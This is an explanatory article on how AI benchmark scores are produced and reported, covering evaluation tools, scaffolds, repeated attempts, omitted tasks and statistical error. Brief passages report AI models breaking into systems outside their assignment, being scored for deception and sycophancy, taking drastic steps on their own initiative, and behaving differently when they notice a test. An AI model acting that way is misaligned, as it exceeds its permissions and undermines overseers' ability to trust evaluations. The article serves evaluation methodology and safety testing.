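# Reporting AI evaluation scores: what evaluation tools can run and what gets published

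## What is an AI evaluation score, and what produces it?

An AI evaluation score is a number that sums up how an AI model did on a set of test tasks, most often the percentage it got right. A *benchmark* is a named set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions or practical jobs, such as adding a feature to a piece of software. Because a benchmark can hold hundreds or thousands of tasks, testers need an *evaluation tool*, a program that sends the tasks to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Widely used tools include lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI; HELM, from Stanford University; and Inspect AI, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with the organisation Meridian Labs. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions with their correct answers, a "solver" that gets an answer out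 of the model, and a scorer that marks it.

Each part involves choices, and they are easiest to see by following a single task through a run.

### A multiple-choice question

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is the hardest part of GPQA, a set of 448 questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-specialists got 34% of the larger set right after more than half an hour each online, while people with or working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. Random guessing would score 25% on average. GPQA-Diamond is no longer difficult for the best models, and the testing company Artificial Analysis now lists it as "legacy" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology, but it is simple enough to make a good first example.

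One of the physics questions in Inspect Evals' *GPQA* documentation describes two quantum states, one lasting about a billionth of a second and the other ten times as long. The model has to pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a spread of energies rather than one exact energy, and here the spread is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, the only option larger than that spread.

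*Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, code posted by the GitHub user tadamcz, runs the GPQA benchmark as the research group Epoch AI does. For each question, the program shuffles the four options and stores the letter of the correct one. It then inserts the question and options into a prompt template, which tells the model to think step by step and finish with a line giving the word "ANSWER" and a letter. The evaluation tool sends this prompt to the model, searches the reply for the letter, compares it with the stored one and records the answer as right or wrong. It does this sixteen times for each of the 198 questions, and the score is the percentage of the 3,168 answers that are right. Inspect Evals reported a score of 71.7% for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 from a single pass through the questions, which means the model answered 142 of the 198 correctly.

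Several settings travel with the prompt:

- *Temperature* controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word; at zero the model takes the likeliest continuation.
- The *token limit* caps the length of the reply, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
- A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that comes before the question, such as "You are a helpful assistant."
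- *Few-shot examples* are solved sample questions placed ahead of the real one to show the model what a good answer looks like.
- *Reasoning effort* is a setting on many recent models for how much working they do before they answer.

None of these is part of the benchmark, so whoever runs the test has to choose them. Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond code in four public tools and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, along with different prompt wording and system prompts. It concluded that "basically everyone is doing their own thing." When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the scores differed by no more than chance could explain. Other settings can make a test useless. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a small model scored 0.08% on a school mathematics benchmark with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024,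 because at eight tokens the replies stopped before they reached an answer.

An evaluation tool also needs a rule for finding the answer in the model's reply. Most GPQA-Diamond tools search for a fixed pattern of characters, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong. Verma marked the same set of mathematics answers with three such rules and got accuracies from 55% to 90%. Patterns often don't work for free-text answers, so testers use a *model judge*, an AI model that reads and grades the answers. The choice of judge is another setting. In the UK AI Security Institute's tool, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another model.

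A *configuration* is the full combination of prompt, sampling settings (such as temperature), limits, task set and scoring method used for a run. The evaluation tool can save it in a *run record*, a log that may also hold every prompt, answer and mark.

### A task for a coding agent

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools and responding to the results. Testing one takes a more elaborate setup. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a current benchmark for coding agents, has 113 programming tasks set in real open-source projects. The sample task on EvalScope's *DeepSWE* page concerns SuperJSON, a library that converts program data to text and back. The agent has to add an option to save an error's "stack", the list of function calls that led to the error, with settings for shortening the list and hiding file paths. The library must behave as before for programmers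 who don't use the option.

A model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file. The *scaffold* is the software that lets the model act as an agent. It supplies the tools and instructions, manages memory and sets the rules for stopping. Datacurve used mini-SWE-agent for every score on its leaderboard. This scaffold is deliberately plain and gives the model little more than a command line. The model writes a command, such as one to list the project's files, and the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In the SuperJSON task, the model might read the existing error-handling code, write the new option, run the project's tests and revise its code after two of them fail. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

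All this happens inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files and programs. The container protects the tester's machine from whatever the model runs and gives every attempt the same starting point. In DeepSWE, the container has no internet access, so the agent cannot look anything up online.

Limits on steps and time matter more here than in a quiz, because an agent that runs out of either has usually produced nothing that works. These limits have no agreed standard. For a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, EvalScope allows 250 steps and 60 seconds per command by default, while Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench* allows 210 seconds per tool call.

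Tests determine the score. When the agent finishes, the evaluation tool copies the agent's changes into a fresh container and runs two groups of tests. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* explains that the code must still pass the project's existing tests, which shows that the agent broke nothing, and must also pass a set of new tests, typically about 38, that the agent never sees. Datacurve also wrote a reference solution for each task, but grading doesn't use it, so any code that behaves correctly passes.

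Each configuration runs through the whole benchmark four times, for a total of 452 attempts. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, charts the share of attempts that pass. This is a form of *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved when one attempt per task counts, often averaged over several runs. The score also depends on the rules for attempts that don't finish. DeepSWE counts an attempt as a failure if the agent runs out of time, but excludes it if the model provider's servers caused a crash.

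Datacurve's software can also run the same 113 tasks with other scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI considers a plain standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends the leading products for finding out how much the best systems can do. Finding that out calls for *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Two testers who put different amounts of work into elicitation can get different scores for the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

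### The two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" has two common meanings in writing about AI evaluation. It can mean an evaluation tool, as in the name lm-evaluation-harness, or a scaffold, as in "the model ran in the Claude Code harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness (or scaffold)". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but notes that in many products "harness" means everything except the model.

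"Evaluation tool" and "scaffold" are the safer terms. An evaluation tool sets up the task, starts the scaffold, which sits between the task and the model, and marks the result. A multiple-choice test needs only the evaluation tool. Some evaluation tools, including Inspect, come with a built-in scaffold, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Who publishes scores, and who acts on them

Developers publish scores for their own models, usually in the launch-day announcement. A score that the model's developer both produced and published is a *first-party result*. A *third-party result* comes from someone independent of the developer. Some third-party results come from specialist testers such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. Vals AI states in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all of its own evaluations. Others come from leaderboards, which are public rankings maintained by a benchmark's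 makers or a university group. Researchers add many more when they test existing models on a new benchmark or alongside a new method.

The same score can appear in several places. For example, Epoch AI's DeepSWE chart takes its data from Datacurve's leaderboard, so the two pages are one piece of evidence. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results into one database. The results came in 31 different formats and cover about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks. The paper labels each result as first-party or third-party because incentives and trustworthiness can differ between the two.

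Companies use evaluation scores to choose which model to buy, and researchers and their funders use them to decide which ideas work and deserve more money. Regulators are also relying on them more. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes growing official emphasis on independent testing before advanced systems go into use, and Batzner and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires risk assessments that others can reproduce. Safety teams use scores to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Like other evaluation scores, these depend on the test setup as well as the model. In preliminary experiments that *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its assignment. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold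 and system prompt of the finished product.

### A score belongs to a model and a protocol

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) writes a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard fixes c and j, and its readers take the result as a fact about the model. They are right only if the scaffold leaves the model every decision the benchmark claims to measure, and better work always earns a higher score. Suppose a benchmark claims to measure whether an agent can tell when a job is finished, but the scaffold ends each run as soon as the tests pass. The score then provides little evidence that the model can make that judgement. The paper allows two fixes: giving the decision back to the model, or presenting the score as one for the whole system.

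A *protocol* is the full configuration and the counting rules that produced a published score. For GPQA-Diamond, it includes the template, the temperature, the token limit, the rule for finding the answer letter and the number of repeats. For DeepSWE, it also includes the limits, the treatment of timeouts and the exact version of the scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench uses the same scaffold and warns that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, because the model issues commands differently in each.

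The protocol's effect on a score varies widely. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol in five scaffolds and got average scores between 69.8 and 73.1, a spread many readers could ignore. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A reader who sees only one score can't tell how much it depends on the protocol.

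Evaluation tools can record most of what that reader would need, but much of it is never published. The *reporting gap* is the difference between what a tool can run and record and what gets published. It consists of unused options, unpublished runs and undocumented settings. Common practice does little to close this gap. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual report on an agent as a single number for each pair of model and benchmark, credited to the model. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Readers need the protocol behind each score to interpret it or compare it with another model's.

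## What can evaluation tools run and record that published results leave out?

When a tester uses a common evaluation tool, most of the protocol is already in files on the tester's computer. These tools also offer far more ways to run a benchmark than a results table can show. HELM, Inspect AI and lm-evaluation-harness all let a tester change the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and how answers are scored, and all three can save what happened on every question.

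### What a tester can change

lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* lists options for the number of few-shot examples, the system prompt, the temperature and the *chat template*. A chat template is the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Developers train chat models on text with these markers, but other models' training data may not include them, so the tester has to decide whether to add them.

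The tester can also switch the prompt format by adding a word to the command. In the "generate" format, the model writes an answer. In the "cloze" format, the tool calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each of the options and counts the most likely one as the model's answer. The two formats test the same knowledge in quite different ways, but both can appear under the same benchmark name.

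More choices follow after the model replies. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes filters that process replies before marking, for example by searching a reply for the answer or taking a majority vote among several replies. The tool then marks the filtered output, reduces repeated attempts at a question to a single mark and combines the marks into a score.

HELM builds its prompts from small pieces. A settings file from Stanford NLP lists 24 fields that a tester can set, including the word before each question and the word before each answer. One field repeats the test with different randomly chosen few-shot examples, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of examples. The file also lists dozens of scoring rules. "Exact match" requires a reply to be identical to the reference answer, "quasi-exact match" allows small differences, and "exact match @5" gives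 credit if any of the top five replies is right. HELM can also alter the questions. The example in HELM's *Code Structure* adds extra spaces to the text, which shouldn't affect the answers of a model that understands the question.

Inspect AI has by far the longest list of options, partly because it also tests agents. *inspect eval*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the main command, includes an option for replacing the solver, which for an agent can mean the whole scaffold. Other options limit the messages, tokens, turns, time or dollars the model can use on each task. Testers can set reasoning effort to one of seven levels. If they repeat the questions, they can keep the average, median, most common or best result. They can also name a fallback model that answers when a Claude model's safety filters refuse a request, in which case the score partly reflects the fallback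 model's performance.

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Format, system prompt, chat template, few-shot examples | Instructions, wording around each part, few-shot examples | System prompt, solver |
| Repeats | Repeated attempts, with the first reply or a majority vote | Several replies per question, several draws of examples | Any number of passes, with five built-in ways to combine them |
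| Limits | Reply length, number of questions | Reply length, number of questions | Tokens, messages, turns, time, cost, number of questions |
| Marking | Answer filters and a choice of metric | Dozens of metrics | Scorers, with one or more model judges |
| Saved for each question | Inputs and outputs | Requests, responses and statistics | Full conversation, marks, errors, time and token use |

A tester who considers four prompt wordings, three numbers of few-shot examples, the chat template on or off, three temperatures, and scoring by pattern matching or by a model judge has 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 possible configurations. Each is a legitimate way to test one model on one benchmark, but a results table normally shows only one of them.

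Nobody needs results for all 144 configurations. The two marking methods can share the same replies, but the tester would still have to collect 72 sets of them. On GPQA-Diamond, that means 14,256 replies for a single pass and 228,096 for the sixteen passes in Epoch AI's setup. Many of the results would also be nearly the same. Epoch AI found that the GPQA-Diamond scores developers report match those from independent runs, even though the public tools use different prompts and temperatures. But readers can't tell from a table whether its one configuration was the tool's default, the benchmark maker's recommendation or the best of several dozen attempts.

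### What the tools save

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect logs every run, and testers have to turn off any parts they don't want. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the model and its settings, the task version, the solver, the limits and the version of each software package. The log also records the exact version of the source code and whether it had uncommitted changes. For each question, it records the text, the correct answer, the whole conversation, the scores, the tokens and time used, any errors and retries, and any limit that ended the attempt. If someone corrects a score afterwards or changes a setting partway through the run, the log can show who did it, when and why.

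HELM's *Tutorial* lists the five files that make up HELM's record: the settings, the questions, every request and response, the statistics for each question, and the overall statistics. The available statistics include the share of replies that hit the token limit. Reporting that share beside the near-zero score that Verma measured under an eight-token limit would help keep readers from mistaking the score for a failure at mathematics.

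lm-evaluation-harness is less consistent. From the command line, it saves the individual questions and answers only if the tester asks for them. The function for running it from Python code, which lm-evaluation-harness also documents, saves them by default. Two people can run the same test with the same tool and end up with very different records.

Publishing these files takes little extra programming. lm-evaluation-harness can upload scores and individual answers to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, either publicly or with access by request. HELM produces a website with a searchable list of runs, and Inspect can pack a folder of logs into a viewer for the web. An Inspect log can run to several gigabytes, but the settings and overall scores are in a separate, much smaller part.

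Full records would close most of the reporting gap, but not all of it, because a log records the settings the tester requested, and the company running the model may apply different ones. Epoch AI tested the model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the right reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A log of those runs would still have listed three different settings.

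### Options that testers never run or never list

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of practical tasks that an agent does through a command line. It works with many scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and its default, Terminus 2. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology document for Gemini 3.5 Flash, reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 results for Terminus 2 only. It links to the public leaderboard with a filter that hides every other scaffold.

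Google ran its own models and took the other companies' scores from the leaderboard, so this restriction to a common scaffold helps the reader by removing one large difference between the rows. But the comparison doesn't measure how well Gemini 3.5 Flash would do in the coding product that a programmer might buy.

For SWE-Bench Pro, Google instead ran its models in an internal version of Antigravity, its own coding product, and averaged five runs. One score therefore describes the model in a public scaffold, and the other describes it in software that outsiders don't have. Google states both choices in its methodology document, but readers can't learn this from the scores alone.

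Leaderboards can impose the same kind of limit on everyone. The DeepSWE leaderboard, for example, uses only one of the scaffolds that Datacurve's software can run. This makes scores easier to compare but hides how much a better scaffold would improve them. The improvement can be large, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### Runs that developers never publish

Sometimes testers run other configurations, or test other versions of the model, and keep the results private. The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, gets replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators let developers enter unreleased models under code names, so a developer could enter several variants of a new model, look at their scores and make only one public.

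*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Arena scores are partly luck, because they depend on who votes and what they ask. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies got different scores. A developer who enters many variants and publishes only the highest score will therefore tend to publish a lucky one, even if the variants are equally good.

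The paper also found that large developers got more of the Arena's data. It estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. The data is valuable because developers can use it to train models towards what Arena visitors like.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, rejected the charge of unfairness and disputed some of the paper's figures. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, that its policy on such tests had been public since 2024, and that scores for unreleased models made no sense on a public leaderboard because nobody could check them. The last argument is a fair reason to leave withdrawn variants out of the ranking, but a much weaker reason to leave out the number of variants, which affects how far a reader should trust the released model's score. LMArena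 could print that number beside the score without revealing anything about the withdrawn models.

### Settings that nobody documents

In other cases, the right run is published but its settings are missing. Google's document on Gemini 3.5 Flash also covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. In its one-sentence note on this benchmark, Google says only that it computed the results for its own models. Some general rules at the top of the document also apply. The table compares all of this information with the fields in an Inspect log. Google doesn't name the tool it used, so the last column shows what a common tool would record, not what Google has on file.

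| What a reader might ask | Google's methodology notes | An Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | gemini-3.5-flash, through the Gemini API | Model name, address and arguments |
| Which sampling settings? | The defaults | Any settings the tester chose |
| How many attempts? | One per question, with an average over "multiple trials" for smaller benchmarks | Number of passes and the rule for combining them |
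| What was the prompt? | Not stated | Every message sent to the model |
| Who or what marked the answers? | Not stated | The scorer, and any model judge with its settings |
| What happened to failed attempts? | Not stated | Errors, retries and limits for each question |
| Which version of the software? | Not stated | Source code and package versions |

The marking matters most here because most questions in Humanity's Last Exam call for a short written answer, and testers usually have a model judge decide whether it matches the reference answer. An outsider can't repeat the marking without the name of the judge. The number of attempts is also unclear, because Google doesn't say which benchmarks count as "smaller".

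Google gives more detail in the same document for OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen. That entry lists the number of runs, the attempts per run, the screen resolution, the maximum number of steps and the software that moves the mouse. A tester could get close to repeating the run from this information. The entry for Humanity's Last Exam would need only a few more lines to be as detailed.

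Batzner and colleagues cite an older example in which Meta's model LLaMA 65B had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The scores differed because the testers had used different evaluation tools. A reader who saw only the scores could not have known this, and might have suspected a mistake or thought they came from two different models.

### Petri, a tool for testing behaviour

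The same gap can exist in safety testing, where the result is often a judgement about how a model behaves. Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses three models. The *auditor* starts from a short scenario description, called a seed, and plays the user in a long conversation with the *target*, the model being tested. The *judge* then reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

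Anthropic has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people outside the company would see Petri's results as neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the handover and the release of Petri 3.0 in May. Meridian Labs' changelog lists updates up to version 3.0.9.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a tool with more than 170 seeds and 38 traits to score, and testers can add their own. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns unless the tester changes the limit. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A tester can also let the auditor write the beginning of the target's reply, or turn on a "realism filter" that catches implausible messages before they reach the target. Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* also lists three options for the target's tools: ones the auditor invents,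 a fixed set, or none. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, each of the three models can have its own temperature and reasoning effort. An add-on called Dish replaces the simulated setting with a real scaffold, and the example on the software site PyPI runs the target inside Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the protocol behind a large set of published results. Two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges from three companies scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per target. The targets used their default sampling settings. Anthropic turned off thinking, the reasoning a model does before it replies, for its own models and OpenAI's, hoping to see a wider range of behaviour. It charted twelve traits in the main text and put the others in an appendix.

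This documentation is good because a reader can work out where every score came from and see what Anthropic didn't test. The results don't show how Claude or GPT models behave with thinking switched on, which is how many people use them. Even a modest extension would be expensive. Testing every combination of thinking, the realism filter and backtracking switched on or off would take eight configurations and produce 8,688 scores per model.

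The realism filter matters because models behave differently when they notice a test. Anthropic found that Claude models typically showed this awareness 37.2% less often with the filter alone, 21.7% less often with rewritten seeds alone and 47.3% less often with both. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after these changes. Anthropic read the conversations and found that this was probably because the temptations had become so subtle that some models missed them. A lower score for bad behaviour could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it didn't notice the temptation.

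Anthropic's published results include the filter, but Petri 3 leaves it off by default. A default audit also uses one auditor and one judge. Running Petri 3 with its default settings is therefore a different test from the one behind Anthropic's charts, though both produce "Petri scores". Smaller differences between versions matter too. Since version 3.0.6, when a judge refuses to read a disturbing conversation, Petri keeps the transcript and records a refusal instead of a score. An average doesn't show how many conversations went unscored, so whoever publishes it needs to report that number separately.

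### Why so much goes unpublished

Running more tests costs money. According to Epoch AI, testers usually run benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same models, it cut this to four runs to save money. A full default Petri audit takes a few hours and, in Meridian Labs' words, "a non-trivial API spend". Prices have been falling, but agent benchmarks have been getting longer. A tester with a fixed budget will usually add another model before testing another temperature setting.

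Time is also short around a launch, because developers want scores on the day of the announcement and independent testers want theirs soon after. Services that host a new model are also least reliable then. Epoch AI found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the more established Qwen3. Some cut replies short or returned nothing. A tester who spends launch week working out whether the model or the host caused each failure has little time left to write up settings.

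Some details have to stay private. A complete log contains every question, so publishing it gives away the test, and later models may train on the answers. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, withholds some of its questions for this reason. The ARC-AGI-2 scores in Google's document come from a "semi-private" set, and ARC Prize verified them. Companies also have trade secrets, and tests of dangerous abilities raise further problems. But people sometimes use secrecy to justify withholding more than they need to. A tester can publish the temperature, the number of attempts and the name of the judge without revealing any questions.

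*The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* (tairc) accepts most of these practical excuses but still objects to leaving out the method, because readers then have to rely on the reputation of whoever published the score. This favors well-known developers over small ones and doesn't help readers who want to check the score.

Developers also have a commercial motive to leave results out. A developer that has run ten reasonable configurations will be tempted to publish only the highest score, because the other nine would weaken the announcement. The published score can be real and repeatable and still mislead people about what a typical user would get. Chatbot Arena's private testing made this kind of selection easy, but any developer with an evaluation tool and a few spare hours can do the same.

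The best reason for publishing results from a single configuration is that it makes models comparable. If every developer chose its own prompt and scaffold, a ranking would partly measure how much work each had put into tuning. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model carries this risk. A narrow, fixed protocol is therefore often good practice, even when the tool could do much more. The problem is that testers don't disclose that they made this choice.

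HELM can repeat a test with several sets of few-shot examples, but the instructions in HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* use a narrow protocol of one set and at most 1,000 questions per run. The page gives both numbers, the settings files to download and the commands to run. That is enough for anyone who thinks one set of examples is too few to change the number of sets from one to three and run the test again.

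## How do repeated attempts, partial test sets and chance enter a published percentage?

After an evaluation tool marks every answer, someone still has to turn the marks into a percentage. The tester may have run each task several times, left out some tasks or tried several configurations, and even a single run of one configuration involves chance. Two testers could publish very different scores from the same run records.

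### Counting repeated attempts

If a model tries a maths question ten times and gets it right three times, its pass@1 on that question is 30%. Averaging pass@1 over ten runs of a whole benchmark measures the same thing as a single run, but the result depends less on chance.

*Pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual formula for estimating it. If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them are right, then

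pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the record are all wrong. For the maths question, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The score for the benchmark is the average over all its tasks.

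Chen and colleagues showed that treating a model's measured success rate as its true rate underestimates, on average, the chance of at least one success in several tries. For a measured rate of 30% and five tries, this method gives 83%.

Under a *majority vote*, the model answers several times and submits its most common answer. This helps a model whose mistakes are scattered but hurts one that keeps making the same mistake. If all seven wrong attempts gave the same answer, a vote among five of the ten attempts would be right 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. If they gave seven different answers, two matching right answers would be enough to win, and the vote would be right about 58% of the time, with ties broken at random.

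*Best-of-n* also starts with several answers, but a selector picks which one to submit. The selector might be another model or a measure of the first model's confidence. A perfect selector would match pass@k, and picking at random would give pass@1.

| Counting rule | What the score tells a user | Attempts a user pays for | Score on the maths question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, single run | How often one answer is right | 1 | 0% or 100%, averaging 30% |
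| Mean over ten runs | The same, with less luck | 1 (the tester pays for 10) | 30% |
| Pass@5 | How often at least one of five answers is right | 5, plus checking them | 92% |
| Majority vote of five | How often the most common answer is right | 5 | 8% to 58% |
| Best of five | How often the selector's choice is right | 5, plus the selector | Up to 92% |

Chen and colleagues reported three different scores for one version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. When it made 100 attempts at each problem and submitted the program it had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs passed the tests.

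The 77.5% is useful to a programmer who has good tests and can throw away the programs that fail them. It is much less useful to someone asking for legal advice, who can't tell which of 100 answers is right. Pass@k can also suit safety testing, because an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

The rule also affects which settings work best. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. Their estimates used 200 attempts per problem, or 32,800 programs in total, compared with 164 for a single run of the benchmark.

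*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine governments and the European Union. It treats pass@k, majority voting and the mean as measures of different things, and recommends that testers document which one they used. It suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

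### Leaving tasks out

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT‑5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, but OpenAI used only 477 because the other 23 didn't run reliably on its systems.

A model that solves 358 of the 477 tasks scores 75.1%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 71.6% (358/500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.2% (381/500) if it solved them all. This range is always 4.6 points wide, because 23 tasks are 4.6% of 500. For GPT-5, the range is about 71.5% to 76.1%.

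OpenAI published the lower end of this range for an earlier model, GPT-4.1, whose score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) doesn't repeat the calculation, but it lists all 23 tasks by name, so anyone with access to the model could run them.

Dropping tasks that a computer can't run is much more defensible than dropping tasks that the model gets wrong. But the missing tasks may still be harder than average, for example because they depend on old or unusual software. The model in the example would need to solve about 17 of the 23 missing tasks to score 75.1% on the full set as well.

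A month after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the problem and now used all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23 added tasks. That is possible, but OpenAI may also have changed the prompt or other settings, and scores vary slightly between runs.

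OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all its models, so the missing tasks didn't make comparisons between those models unfair. Comparisons with other testers' results were harder. Epoch AI used 484 tasks, according to its SWE-bench Verified page, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, but DeepSWE has a similar problem. It excludes attempts that crash because of the provider's servers, so the number that the tester divides by can differ from model to model.

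### How much of a score is luck

A model that gets 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond would probably get a slightly different score on another 198 questions of the same kind. The *standard error* estimates how large such differences typically are. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For 77% on 198 questions, this is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means roughly 6 points. The model's accuracy on this kind of question could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 83%.

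Scientists in other fields routinely publish standard errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, found that standard errors were largely missing from question-and-answer tests of AI models and worked out how to apply them. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. In its guidance, the International Network now also asks for standard errors or confidence intervals.

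The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Repeated attempts can lead to a similar mistake. Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond setup produces 3,168 answers, sixteen to each of 198 questions. Putting 3,168 into the formula would give a standard error of only 0.7 points, which is too small because these answers contain much less information than answers to 3,168 different questions.

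Miller separates the luck in a score into two parts, one from the questions in the benchmark and one from the answers the model happened to give. If V is the variance (the square of the standard error, before dividing by the number of questions), then for K runs

variance of the score = (V from questions + V from answers / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes the two parts 1/12 and 1/6. On 198 questions, the standard error would then be 3.6 points for one run, 2.5 for four runs and 2.2 for sixteen. No number of runs would bring it below 2.1 without more questions.

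Some testers set the temperature to zero to make the answers less random. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at zero. A question the model would get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a 40% question one it always gets wrong. In that case, the randomness in the answers disappears, but the differences between questions grow. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't reduce. According to the International Network, answers can still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests.

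The chance involved in which questions a test includes matters when the score is meant to describe performance beyond those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out statistical methods for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions like them. With enough runs, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the GPQA-Diamond questions while it remains unclear which is better at similar science questions.

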